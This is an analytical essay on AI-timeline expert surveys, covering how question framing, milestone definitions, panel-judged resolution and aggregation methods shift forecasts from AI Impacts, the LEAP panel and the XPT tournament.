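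The same gap appears in the raw answers, before any curve fitting. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers about HLMI from the 2023 edition:

| Chance named in the question | Median answer | Span named in the question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years | 10% |
| 50% | 20 years | 20 years | 30% |
| 90% | 50 years | 40 years | 50% |

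The two groups can be compared directly at 20 years. The typical researcher in one group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by then, and the typical researcher in the other gave it 30%.

If every researcher has a definite probability curve in mind, the medians from the two questions should agree. A researcher gives 2043 a chance of at least 50% exactly when that researcher's own 50% year is 2043 or earlier, so if half of the researchers meet one condition, the same half meet the other. A median of probabilities and a median of years therefore give the same point on the group's curve, as Adamczewski notes in comparing ways to combine the answers. Averages don't have this property, but the gap also appears in the medians, so the method of summarizing can't have caused it.

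The difference between the groups is clearer for shop work. Asked about 2043, the median researcher in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance that machines could fully do a retail salesperson's job by then. In the fixed-probabilities group, only about 15% named a later year for a 50% chance. The groups were even further apart at the 90% level. The fixed-years group's median for 2073 was 90%, while about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group named a much earlier year for a 90% chance.

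Researchers within each group also disagree a great deal. In the group given fixed years, the middle half of answers about salespeople in 2043 ranged from 30% to 90%. This disagreement matters less in larger surveys, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But the form of the question shifts a whole group's answers in the same direction, so surveying more people does not reduce its effect.

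The gap was already there in the first edition. For several milestones, the median number of years in one group happened to equal one of the spans offered to the other. The medians in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) allow these direct comparisons:

| Milestone | Years ahead | Chance, fixed-probabilities group | Chance, fixed-years group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 50% | 50% |
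| Truck driver | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 10% | 5% |
| Surgeon | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| HLMI | 40 | 50% | 30% |

The forecasts for occupations are about machines that could do the whole job better and more cheaply than people. The two groups agreed exactly about truck drivers in ten years' time. They differed about surgeons in fifty years' time, with one group thinking automation very likely and the other giving it an even chance. AI Impacts says that the fixed-years form "universally" produces later forecasts. That is right for the curves as a whole, but the size of the gap varies a lot between milestones.

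The effect does not seem to depend on expertise in AI. Before the 2016 survey, AI Impacts tried the questions on workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. According to AI Impacts' page *Chance date bias*, these workers also gave later forecasts when asked for a probability rather than a year. Zhang and colleagues found that the form of the question also affected forecasts of HLMI in their 2019 survey, although two of them, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, had also worked on the 2016 survey.

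The gap also affects comparisons with older surveys. Surveys before 2016 normally asked for years, and their median dates for something like HLMI fell between 2035 and 2050. Comparing those dates with the 2016 headline of 2061 exaggerates how much later the 2016 respondents expected HLMI, because half of them were asked for probabilities, which produces later dates.

### Comparing one edition with another

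A fixed-years question counts from the date of the survey, so "within 20 years" meant by 2036 in the 2016 edition and by 2043 in the 2023 edition. The median probability given for HLMI within 20 years rose from 10% to 30% between those editions, but the deadline also moved seven years later, so the rise may not be entirely a change of opinion.

The 2016 group gave a median probability of 10% for 2036 and 30% for 2056, so a straight line between those points gives about 17% for 2043. The 2023 group gave 2043 a 30% chance. The forecast for 20 years ahead therefore rose from 10% to 30%. Roughly 7 of those 20 percentage points come from the later deadline, and the other 13 come from changed opinions or a changed sample.

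A forecast can also change when the answer stays the same. If researchers had said "30% within 20 years" in both editions, their forecast would have become seven years later, moving from 30% by 2036 to 30% by 2043. Such a delay can be legitimate, as in the earlier example of a constant yearly chance.

Fixed-probabilities answers are easier to compare across editions of the survey, because adding the number of years to the survey date gives a calendar year. The median answers for a 50% chance of HLMI, 40 years in 2016 and 20 years in 2023, become 2056 and 2043. For fixed-years answers, an analyst has to fit a curve to each response, then read off the probability for the same calendar year in both editions. Adamczewski gives this as one reason for fitting curves. The comparison then depends partly on the curve's shape between the points respondents gave.

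Grace and colleagues tested the shift from 2060 to 2047 using only the fixed-probabilities group, and found that chance would very rarely produce one that large (p = 0.0001). They also point out that the fixed-years group's forecast of 34 years in 2023 was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. This comparison understates how far the fixed-years group moved, because the 2022 figure included the sooner dates of researchers who answered the other form. The shift was therefore real, but the 17-year gap between the two forms in the 2023 edition was larger than the 13-year shift between editions.

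### Possible causes

A good explanation of the gap has to show why people give lower chances when asked for a probability, earlier dates when asked for a year, or both.

Anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to be pulled toward a number they have just seen, might explain the difference between answers to the two kinds of question. A researcher who reads "10 years, 20 years, 40 years" may take those spans as a hint about when HLMI could plausibly arrive, and so assign a modest chance to the first and a larger one to the last. A researcher who reads "10%, 50%, 90%" has to find a year for each and may choose years that feel like the near, middle and far future. In 2023 the median answers for HLMI were 5, 20 and 50 years, which would fit that pattern.

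Respondents did pay attention to the milestone, however. The 2016 fixed-years group saw the same three spans for truck drivers and AI researchers, but its median probabilities were 50%, 75% and 95% for truck drivers and 0%, 1% and 10% for AI researchers. Anchoring may have shifted these answers, but it did not determine them. To test how much the spans matter, a survey could offer some respondents 10, 20 and 40 years and others 20, 50 and 100, then check whether the two groups gave the same probability for 20 years. AI Impacts offered everyone in the fixed-years group the same spans for any given milestone, so its data cannot be used for this test.

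Another difference is that answers in years have no upper limit, while a probability cannot go above 100%. A researcher who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive can type a million years, and some typed very large numbers. Adamczewski found that the mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI in 2023 was 1,310 years, against a median of 20. For a 90% chance, the mean was about 457,000 years. But these extreme answers can't explain why the fixed-probabilities group gives earlier forecasts, because they make that group's forecasts look later. Their size also doesn't affect the median, since a million years is just one more answer above the middle.

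The limits on percentages could also contribute. When people are almost certain that something will happen, their mistakes can only go down from 100%, which would lower a group's answers at long spans and flatten its curve. AI Impacts did find that the fixed-years curves were a little flatter. At short spans, though, mistakes can only go up from 0%, so the same reasoning predicts answers that are too high. The fixed-years group's answers were lower there too, and for surgeons in ten years' time they were half as high.

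Estimates of small probabilities can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case from Karger and colleagues (2023), who asked college graduates for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe for humanity. The estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when the question gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". AI researchers may also type 1% or 5% when they mean something far smaller. Grace doubts that this happens much, because someone whose real guess is one in a million would more naturally type 0 or 1 than 5.

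If researchers do overstate tiny chances, correcting for this would widen the gap, because it would lower the fixed-years group's answers, which are already lower. Rounding small chances down to zero would instead help to explain the gap, and the median fixed-years answer for the automation of every occupation within ten years was 0% in 2023. Neither habit can explain why the groups gave 90% and 50% for surgeons in fifty years' time, since neither probability is small.

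Asking for a year may also suggest that the event will happen. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will never be built has no natural answer when asked how many years it will take to have a 90% chance of existing. They have to enter an enormous number, leave the box empty, or ignore their doubt and name a year. Those who ignore their doubt would give earlier dates, which fits the observed difference between the two question types. A fixed-years question lets them express the doubt, because they can give a low percentage for 40 years. AI Impacts could test this explanation by letting respondents answer "never", or by first asking everyone for the chance that the event ever happens.

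More than one of these causes could be at work. The random split makes it implausible that the groups held different opinions, and the Mechanical Turk results make it implausible that the cause is peculiar to AI researchers. The cause is otherwise unknown, and Zhang and colleagues still listed it as a question for future research six years after the first edition.

### Which form to believe

Nobody knows which form gives more accurate forecasts, as AI Impacts acknowledges. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a report on a later expert survey, made the same point about the 2016 edition and added that no statistical analysis supported the comparison between the forms. AI Impacts combines the two groups instead of choosing between them, which is a sensible hedge, but there is no evidence that the truth lies between their answers. Grace and colleagues treat the gap as a reason to trust the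 survey's dates less, since answers that change so much with the wording are unlikely to be accurate under any one wording.

Once the forecast dates pass, the answers can be checked to see which group came closer. The ten-year forecasts in the 2016 edition ended in 2026, but for whole occupations they help little with this comparison because the two groups gave similar answers. Both put the probability for truck drivers at 50%. For surgeons they gave 10% and 5%, which are too close for one outcome to distinguish. The 20-year answers differ more, such as 90% against 60% for retail salespeople, but they can't be checked until 2036.

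The narrower tasks offer a better test, since the 2016 respondents thought many of them were as likely as not to be achieved within a decade. But the outcomes are not independent, because the same advances in AI bring many tasks within reach at once. Unexpectedly fast progress over the decade would favor the fixed-probabilities form on most tasks simply because that form gives earlier dates, and slow progress would favor the other form.

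## Defining the capability and deciding when it has arrived

In its 2023 survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts asked one group when machines would be able to do every task, which it called high-level machine intelligence, and another when machines would be able to do every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Describing the capability differently therefore moved the forecast by 69 years, while asking for a probability instead of a year moved the forecast for tasks by 17 years.

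### Every task or every occupation

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL), as Grace and colleagues define it, requires that for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

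Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI. It might even arrive a little earlier, because FAOL requires only that somebody could build the machines. Yet the researchers have put FAOL more than sixty years later in every edition of the survey for which AI Impacts has reported both dates:

| Edition | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
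|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

At lower probabilities the dates are much closer. In 2023 the researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. They point to two differences in what respondents read before answering. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption, so the FAOL group could allow for wars and economic collapse.

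That instruction probably explains only part of the gap. A straight line between the two published points for FAOL gives about a 15% chance by 2047, compared with 50% for HLMI. If fear of disruption were the only reason for the lower figure, the researchers would have to think there is about a 70% chance of a disruption that prevents FAOL by then (1 − 0.15/0.50). The real curve may well be above the straight line in the early decades, but even a 25% chance by 2047 would imply a 50% chance of disruption.

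The other difference is the order of the questions. Before answering about all occupations, the FAOL group estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Each person then named an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, and gave a date for that too. Someone who has just done this is unlikely to give an earlier date for all occupations. The HLMI group was not asked about a hard case and may have pictured a typical task. AI Impacts could test this by asking some respondents about FAOL without the earlier questions, or by first asking the HLMI group which task machines will master last.

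Some respondents may also think a job is more than its tasks. A head teacher is responsible for a school as well as for writing its timetable, and some might not count that broader responsibility as a task. The HLMI question doesn't specify whether it counts.

AI Impacts also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would get there in 19 years, which is closer to the survey's forecast of 24 years for HLMI than to its 93 for FAOL. This is weak support for the HLMI date, because HLMI can't arrive until the slowest area reaches human level, and the median doesn't show when that will happen.

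Anyone quoting the survey can therefore cite either 2047 or 2116, and some later analyses combine the answers to both questions into one figure.

### LEAP's question about AGI

A longer definition can remove some of this ambiguity. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote one for LEAP, its repeated survey of experts and superforecasters. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the institute invited computer scientists with highly cited or top-rated papers, economists, employees of AI companies and staff of policy organizations. In the first three surveys 339 experts took part, of whom 119 worked in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. The institute also recruited 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public.

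Each survey has five or six questions, and the institute pays experts about $167 for each survey they complete. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Panelists also write down their reasons, and the institute awards prizes for accuracy and for good explanations.

The experts who joined differed somewhat from the full invitation list. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that aims to use resources to do the most good, compared with 14% of the list. Employees of the top AI companies made up 8% of respondents but 18% of the list. The institute gives underrepresented groups more weight to correct for this, which did not substantially change its results.

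In April and May 2026 the institute asked the panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). To count as AGI, a system has to be commercially available and meet two further conditions, which the Forecasting Research Institute set out as follows:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
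- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

This definition is easier to meet than HLMI in some ways, because it leaves out physical work and up to a tenth of the remaining tasks in each job, and it allows the machine to cost more than a person. It is harder in others because the machine has to beat someone better than nine in ten of their colleagues, and customers have to be able to buy it. The reference to 2025 keeps the standard from rising as professionals become more productive by using AI.

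Even a careful definition can change when it is summarized. A note to the institute's account of the results describes AGI as a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. The best person in a profession is well above the 90th percentile, so a reader who saw only the note would have a harder milestone in mind.

Panelists forecast when LEAP's panel would agree that AGI exists, not when AGI would exist. The institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100, and for the year this will happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

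### Turning a conditional year into an ordinary one

The 2050 date is conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100. The institute's heading for the result omits this condition and gives the median forecast as AGI "by 2050". The overall chance for a given year is the conditional chance multiplied by 0.8.

| By | Chance if most panelists agree before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
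| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%. The overall median comes later, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, so a straight line between them puts the median at about 2057. Superforecasters' overall chance by 2047 is also 40%.

These figures are approximate, because the 80% and the 2050 are each the median of many answers, and multiplying medians does not give the median of the products. For example, three experts might give AGI an 80%, 95% and 50% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 90%, 50% and 20% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%, but the experts' overall chances for 2050 are 72%, 47.5% and 10%, with a median of 47.5%. Only the individual answers could show how large the error is for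 the real panel.

Both years are later than the 2047 that researchers gave for HLMI in 2023, even though LEAP's definition of AGI excludes all physical work. That would be odd if the same people had answered both questions, but the respondents, survey dates and questions all differed, so no one can say how much of the difference comes from the definition.

### A panel as the judge

Panel-judged resolution means settling a forecast by asking a group of people, at the deadline, whether the event has happened. LEAP resolves its AGI question by the judgment of a majority of panelists. For a list of weaknesses in AI systems, such as made-up information and poor long-term memory, the institute will ask panelists in January 2031 whether each is still serious and record the percentage who agree. The panel is also a fallback when a quantity has not been measured. For example, if no suitable study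 of AI use at work exists on the resolution date, panelists will estimate the figure themselves.

Panels are useful mainly because some important questions have no obvious measurement. Nobody publishes a statistic on whether AI outperforms good professionals in every office job, and an existing test may be obsolete long before 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgments when a topic is hard to score objectively, as with long-range scenarios. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier research in which combined expert estimates of this kind proved accurate in hindsight.

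But a panel can decide that AGI has arrived before or after it actually does. An expert who expects AGI in 2040 should answer 2045 if they think colleagues will take five years to accept it, and earlier than 2040 if they think impressive demonstrations will fool those colleagues. The published median therefore mixes beliefs about AI with beliefs about how the panel will judge it. Panelists can also disagree about whether AI has already reached a given level. One of the LEAP researchers reported that some panelists in 2025 thought AI had already reached the level the institute had described as slow progress for 2030, while critics of the survey thought that level was close to AGI.

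The panel will also change. The invited experts were 40 years old on average in 2025 and would be 114 in 2099, so people who have not yet joined, or been born, may decide the AGI question. For a question that ends in 2030, the institute promised to recruit judges in fixed proportions if the panel's makeup had changed significantly, with 40% from computer science and 10% from economics. By the third survey, 22% of the experts were from computer science and 20% from economics. The mix may not matter much, because the institute found only small differences between the forecasts of the four professions.

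### The dispute over slow, moderate and rapid progress

LEAP's first survey, in summer 2025, described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. A capability counted if a machine could do the work as reliably as a 2025 professional and at no greater cost, even if nobody used it.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take a person 8 hours | AI can do almost all of those that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
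| Novels | Need heavy rewriting by people | Publishable with normal editing | Worthy of a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with some help | Do the same in any American home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each level best matched the progress made. The experts' average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

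When Murphy and colleagues first published their report in November 2025, they presented these percentages as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. Within days, Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that the share of a panel that will vote for an outcome is not the probability that it will happen. If a pollster predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be 90%. An expert who is barely confident that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" also gives the same answer as one who is certain of it.

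Bouchard also gave the example of a volcano that someone thinks is 51% likely to erupt by 2050. A surveyor asks this person what share of volcanologists will then say that it has erupted. Bouchard reasoned that the person should answer 100%, because almost all volcanologists will agree one way or the other. But the best answer depends on the scoring. The institute scores such estimates by squared error, which favors the average of the possible outcomes, here 0.51 × 100 + 0.49 × 0 = 51. A predicted share can therefore equal a probability if the forecaster understands the scoring and expects the judges to be unanimous and correct.

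Judges of AI progress are unlikely to be unanimous, so the share of a panel that an expert expects to choose "rapid" can differ from the probability the expert gives to rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, gives the example of an expert who puts the chance of rapid progress at 23%, and who expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. When asked what share will choose "rapid", this expert should answer 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36%.

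Running the same calculation backwards shows that the published 23% is consistent with very different chances of rapid progress. If the average expert expected 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" when progress was rapid and 20% when it wasn't, an answer of 23% implies a chance of rapid progress of (23 − 20) / (90 − 20), or about 4%. If the expected shares were 80% and 5%, the implied chance is 24%. The institute did not ask for these shares, so the survey doesn't provide enough information to choose between 4% and 24%.

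The institute's researchers defended the design, saying they wanted a question they could score even if people still disagree in 2030 about which level AI has reached. Ezra Karger, the institute's director of research, gave the example of Bob, a stubborn panelist who will say that progress is rapid whatever happens. Karger thought Bob's prediction of the other experts' verdict, which a researcher can check, was more useful than Bob's own verdict. titotal replied that one question can't separate a person's view of AI progress from their view of how the panel will judge it. A person who trusts the panel and thinks rapid progress is 50% likely may give the same answer as a person who thinks the panel will choose at random.

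By early December the institute had rewritten the passages, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quoted the new version that month, in which the average expert thinks that 23% of panelists will say "rapid" and 28% will say "slow". The new text matches the question, but it is still unclear what respondents had in mind. The descriptions of the three levels ran to more than three pages, and the question appeared only at the start. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted he had misread it. The institute had already dropped a question about AI in schools because panelists understood it in opposite ways.

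For future surveys, titotal proposed asking experts directly for the chance of each level, then for the level the panel is most likely to choose, and then for the share of the panel who would agree if the expert turned out to be right. The institute can score the forecasts about the panel, and the direct question records what the expert believes. The 2026 AGI question is clearer than the one about the three levels because it asks for the probability of a majority rather than a share of votes, but it still has no direct question beside it.

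Karger also argued that critics had made too much of one question, since the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted this but pointed out that only a few of the 18 questions concerned AI progress in general, and that readers were most likely to repeat this one.

Bouchard also objected that the slow level seemed to describe something close to AGI. If even the lowest option includes a great deal of progress, respondents may take that much progress for granted. Bouchard pointed out that Metaculus users, who tend to expect fast progress, gave a median date of mid-2032 for a reliable general household robot, a year and a half after the deadline for the slow level. A researcher from the institute replied that respondents could choose "slow" as the best match for anything below it, and agreed that the report should have said "best matching".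 The 28% for "slow" therefore also covers futures in which AI barely improves.

The complaint has held up better for robots than for software. In May 2026 METR was already warning about the reliability of its measurements above 16 hours, which is twice the length of the freelance jobs in the "slow" level, though METR's tasks are more clearly defined than a client's. The institute could have added one line offering an option for progress below "slow", which would have shown whether respondents were choosing "slow" only because there was no lower option.

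### Benchmarks, mathematicians and Nick Bostrom

Other forecasts leave less to opinion. LEAP also asked for the highest score that any AI would reach by certain dates on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems that usually take experts hours or days. The research group Epoch AI runs the test and reports the scores, so the institute normally only has to look up the result.

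The institute still had to write rules for what to do if Epoch changed the problems, a model had seen them in training, or Epoch stopped reporting scores once models solved more than 90%. In those cases, the institute would pay for a test on the original problems if it could, and otherwise consult at least three experts from outside the panel. A benchmark therefore reduces but does not entirely remove the need for judges. It also measures less, since a score of 75%, the experts' median forecast for 2030, would not show whether AI could do a mathematician's job.

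The institute asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. For the answer to be yes, Clay has to report a solution, and a majority of five specialists has to agree that AI's part was original and important and that people would probably not have managed it without AI. Their verdict should be more reliable than a vote by economists and policy staff on all office work, because the question is narrow and the specialists know the subject.

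Under LEAP's rules, the answer is "no" without a credible report from Clay, however good the proof is.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) used one person's judgment as a test for AGI. Over four months, superforecasters and experts forecast catastrophes and related events, including whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher known for his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. They also predicted when a single AI system would pass four tests. It had to pass for human in a two-hour conversation with a skeptical questioner, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play.

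*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) compares those answers with a post-tournament survey in which the institute asked participants directly about AGI. The experts in the table include specialists in nuclear and biological risk as well as AI.

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
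| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% |
| One system passes the four tests | 2060 | 2046 |
| AGI by 2070, asked directly | 13% | 25% |

Interpolating linearly between the superforecasters' figures for 2050 and 2100 gives a 50% chance of Bostrom's affirmation by about 2077. That is 17 years after their date for the four tests, so they seem to have thought a system could pass all four without persuading Bostrom. The same method gives a 42% chance of an affirmation by 2070, over three times the 13% for AGI.

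Part of that difference must come from the definition. The later survey described AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation, and Bostrom might accept less. The groups also differed, since 78 superforecasters answered the later survey and about 30 had forecast Bostrom's verdict. Only the tournament rewarded accuracy. News probably doesn't explain the difference, because OpenAI released ChatGPT while the later survey was running, which should have made AGI seem closer.

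One person's statement appeals to forecasters because it is easy to look up, but it depends on that person's private standard and on their being alive to make it. Bostrom, for example, was born in 1973 and would be 127 in 2100, so he probably could not settle a forecast that runs that far.

Hadshar found that forecasters gave inconsistent answers even within the later survey. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070 when asked for a probability, but 38% agreed when asked whether AGI would arise within 50 years (by the end of 2072). Among experts, 36% gave it at least an even chance and 61% agreed.

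## Combining many answers into one forecast

Researchers who answer the same question give very different dates. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts combined the answers into a headline year of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). It fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Some other reasonable ways of combining the answers would have moved that year by decades.

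### Fitting a curve to three answers

AI Impacts first discards incomplete answers and answers that make no sense, such as probabilities that fall as the years pass. The counts that Grace and colleagues give for 2023 add up to 1,356 discarded answers out of 17,793, or about 8%. Some respondents typed "never" or "infinity" instead of a number, and AI Impacts changed these to 100,000,000 years. The exact figure hardly affects the average, because a curve that takes that long to reach 10% stays close to zero throughout this century.

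The curve is a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. It has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches along the time axis. Adjusting them can make the curve pass through two points, but a third point may not lie on it. Suppose a researcher gives an event a 10% chance within 5 years and a 50% chance within 20. The only gamma curve through both points reaches 90% after about 53 years. If the researcher's 90% answer was 50 years, the curve fits well. If it was 150 years, no gamma curve can match all three answers, and the curve through the first two gives more than 99.9% at 150 years.

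When no fitted curve can match every answer, AI Impacts picks the curve with the smallest total squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities. Adamczewski found that this rule often fits two answers closely and misses the third badly, and that the badly missed answer is always the 10% or the 90% one. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years (odds of 9 to 1), but the fitted curve gave 99.98% (about 5,000 to 1).

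Squared error allows this because a curve can't go above 100%. Overshooting a 90% answer therefore never costs more than 0.1², or 0.01, while missing the 50% answer by 30 points costs 0.09. Adamczewski recommends log loss instead. If p is the stated probability and q the fitted one, the log loss is −[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)], which grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1. Here is what each rule charges for two errors of about ten points, beyond what a perfect fit would cost:

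| Stated | Fitted | Squared error | Extra log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 99.98% | 0.01 | 0.53 |

Log loss penalizes the second error about 26 times as heavily as the first, so using it discourages fits that turn "probably" into "certainly". Adamczewski also tried curves of his own design that pass exactly through all three points. Their mathematical details are proprietary, but he published the fitted results.

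The combined forecast hardly moved when Adamczewski changed the type of curve or the rule for fitting it to each respondent's answers. Minimizing squared error produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of respondents, but most of the other fits were acceptable. Adamczewski says he doesn't fully understand why the effect on the combined forecast is so small.

### Averaging the curves

For each year, AI Impacts takes the mean of the probabilities from each person's curve, and these means form the group's curve. An analyst could instead take the mean of the years in which each person's curve reaches 50%.

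The two methods can give very different results. Suppose one researcher is nearly sure that HLMI will arrive within a few years of 2035, and another is nearly sure it will arrive within a few years of 2075. Averaging probabilities gives a 50% chance around each date. Averaging years gives 2055, which both researchers consider almost impossible. In *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, a paper on combining epidemic models, Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) base the choice of method on what the disagreement represents. If each forecast describes a different possible future, the combined forecast should keep them all, as averaging probabilities does. Averaging years cancels the noise if the forecasts are noisy versions of a single underlying forecast.

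Averaging years doesn't work for ESPAI because some respondents gave enormous numbers. For a 10% chance of full automation of labor, the median answer in 2023 was 40 years and the mean was 508,000. Two answers of "never" among the roughly 390 people asked for years would be enough to produce that mean.

A third method, the geometric mean of odds, gives more weight to extreme probabilities. The analyst converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the odds of all n forecasters together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. Adamczewski compares it with the ordinary mean for two pairs of forecasts:

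| Two forecasts | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

In the second pair, one forecaster gives the event a probability of 0.1% instead of 1%. The mean of probabilities barely changes, while the geometric mean of odds falls by two thirds. The geometric mean's greater sensitivity is an advantage if the forecaster had a good reason for the lower probability, and a drawback if the forecaster was overconfident.

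The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the ordinary mean with an example. Exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. By symmetry each event should get one third, which is what the ordinary mean gives. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5%. The post also notes that if one expert is right and nobody knows which, averaging the probabilities is the correct calculation.

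One reply to the post gives a counterexample in which nine people say that a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The ordinary mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. Other replies report that on settled yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, the median and the geometric mean of odds have consistently been more accurate than the ordinary mean. No question about HLMI has been settled, so this is only indirect evidence about how best to combine the survey's answers.

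The geometric mean of odds is also hard to apply because, in nearly every year, some respondents' curves are so close to 0 or 1 that a computer rounds them to exactly 0 or 1. A single zero makes the whole product zero. An analyst can cap the extremes, for instance by raising everything below 1% to 1%, but the choice of cap largely determines the result. Adamczewski found that the ordinary mean gives roughly the same curve as the geometric mean of odds with caps at about 10% and 90%. He considers those caps too severe because the survey asks half of its respondents for their 10% and 90% years.

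The median is the simplest alternative. Extreme forecasts don't move it, and taking the median probability for each year gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability. But the median can leave out a large minority. If seven people give an event a 2% chance by 2060 and three give it 90%, the mean is 28.4% and the median is 2%. Forecasts of full automation of labor were similarly split, with most respondents giving very low probabilities for 2040 and 2060 and a minority giving high ones.

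By 2500, most respondents are almost certain that every occupation could be automated, but the doubters pull the mean probability well below the median. A median curve starts lower than a mean curve and ends higher, so it makes the group look more certain about the timing.

AI Impacts gives every respondent equal weight. More complicated weights would need a record of who had been right before, which doesn't exist for forecasts of this kind. Even where such records exist, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), the simple average often does better than more sophisticated schemes, probably because errors in estimating the weights cancel out the gains.

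### A second analysis of the same answers

In December 2024, AI Impacts published Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 answers. He used the median instead of the mean and his own curves instead of gamma curves. He also merged the question about all tasks with the question about all occupations, because he considered them two ways of asking the same thing. More than twice as many people had answered about tasks, so he resampled the answers about occupations to give both questions equal weight.

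| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adamczewski, tasks and occupations merged | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
| Earlier method, tasks only (HLMI) | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Earlier method, occupations only | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

Adamczewski's table gives 2110 as the 50% year for occupations, but Grace and colleagues published 2116, which his text also quotes. He doesn't explain the six-year difference, though it is small compared with the gap of more than sixty years between tasks and occupations.

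The 26-year shift from 2047 to 2073 comes almost entirely from merging the questions. When Adamczewski kept them separate, his methods gave nearly the same 50% years as the earlier analysis. Switching to the median had more effect at the ends of the curve. An average of the tasks curve and the occupations curve must reach 80% between 2110 and 2843, so merging alone can't explain the 80% year of 2103.

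Adamczewski also rated his confidence in his own choices. He was highly confident that his curves were an improvement, though they hardly affect the result. He had very low confidence in using the median, which affects the result a lot, and said he chose it for convenience. He was moderately confident about merging the questions.

He merged them mainly because he thought readers remember only one number and, if the survey offers two, can pick the one they like. Of 20 articles he looked at that cite the 2023 survey, seven reported a date for tasks or occupations. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both, and none gave only the much later date for occupations.

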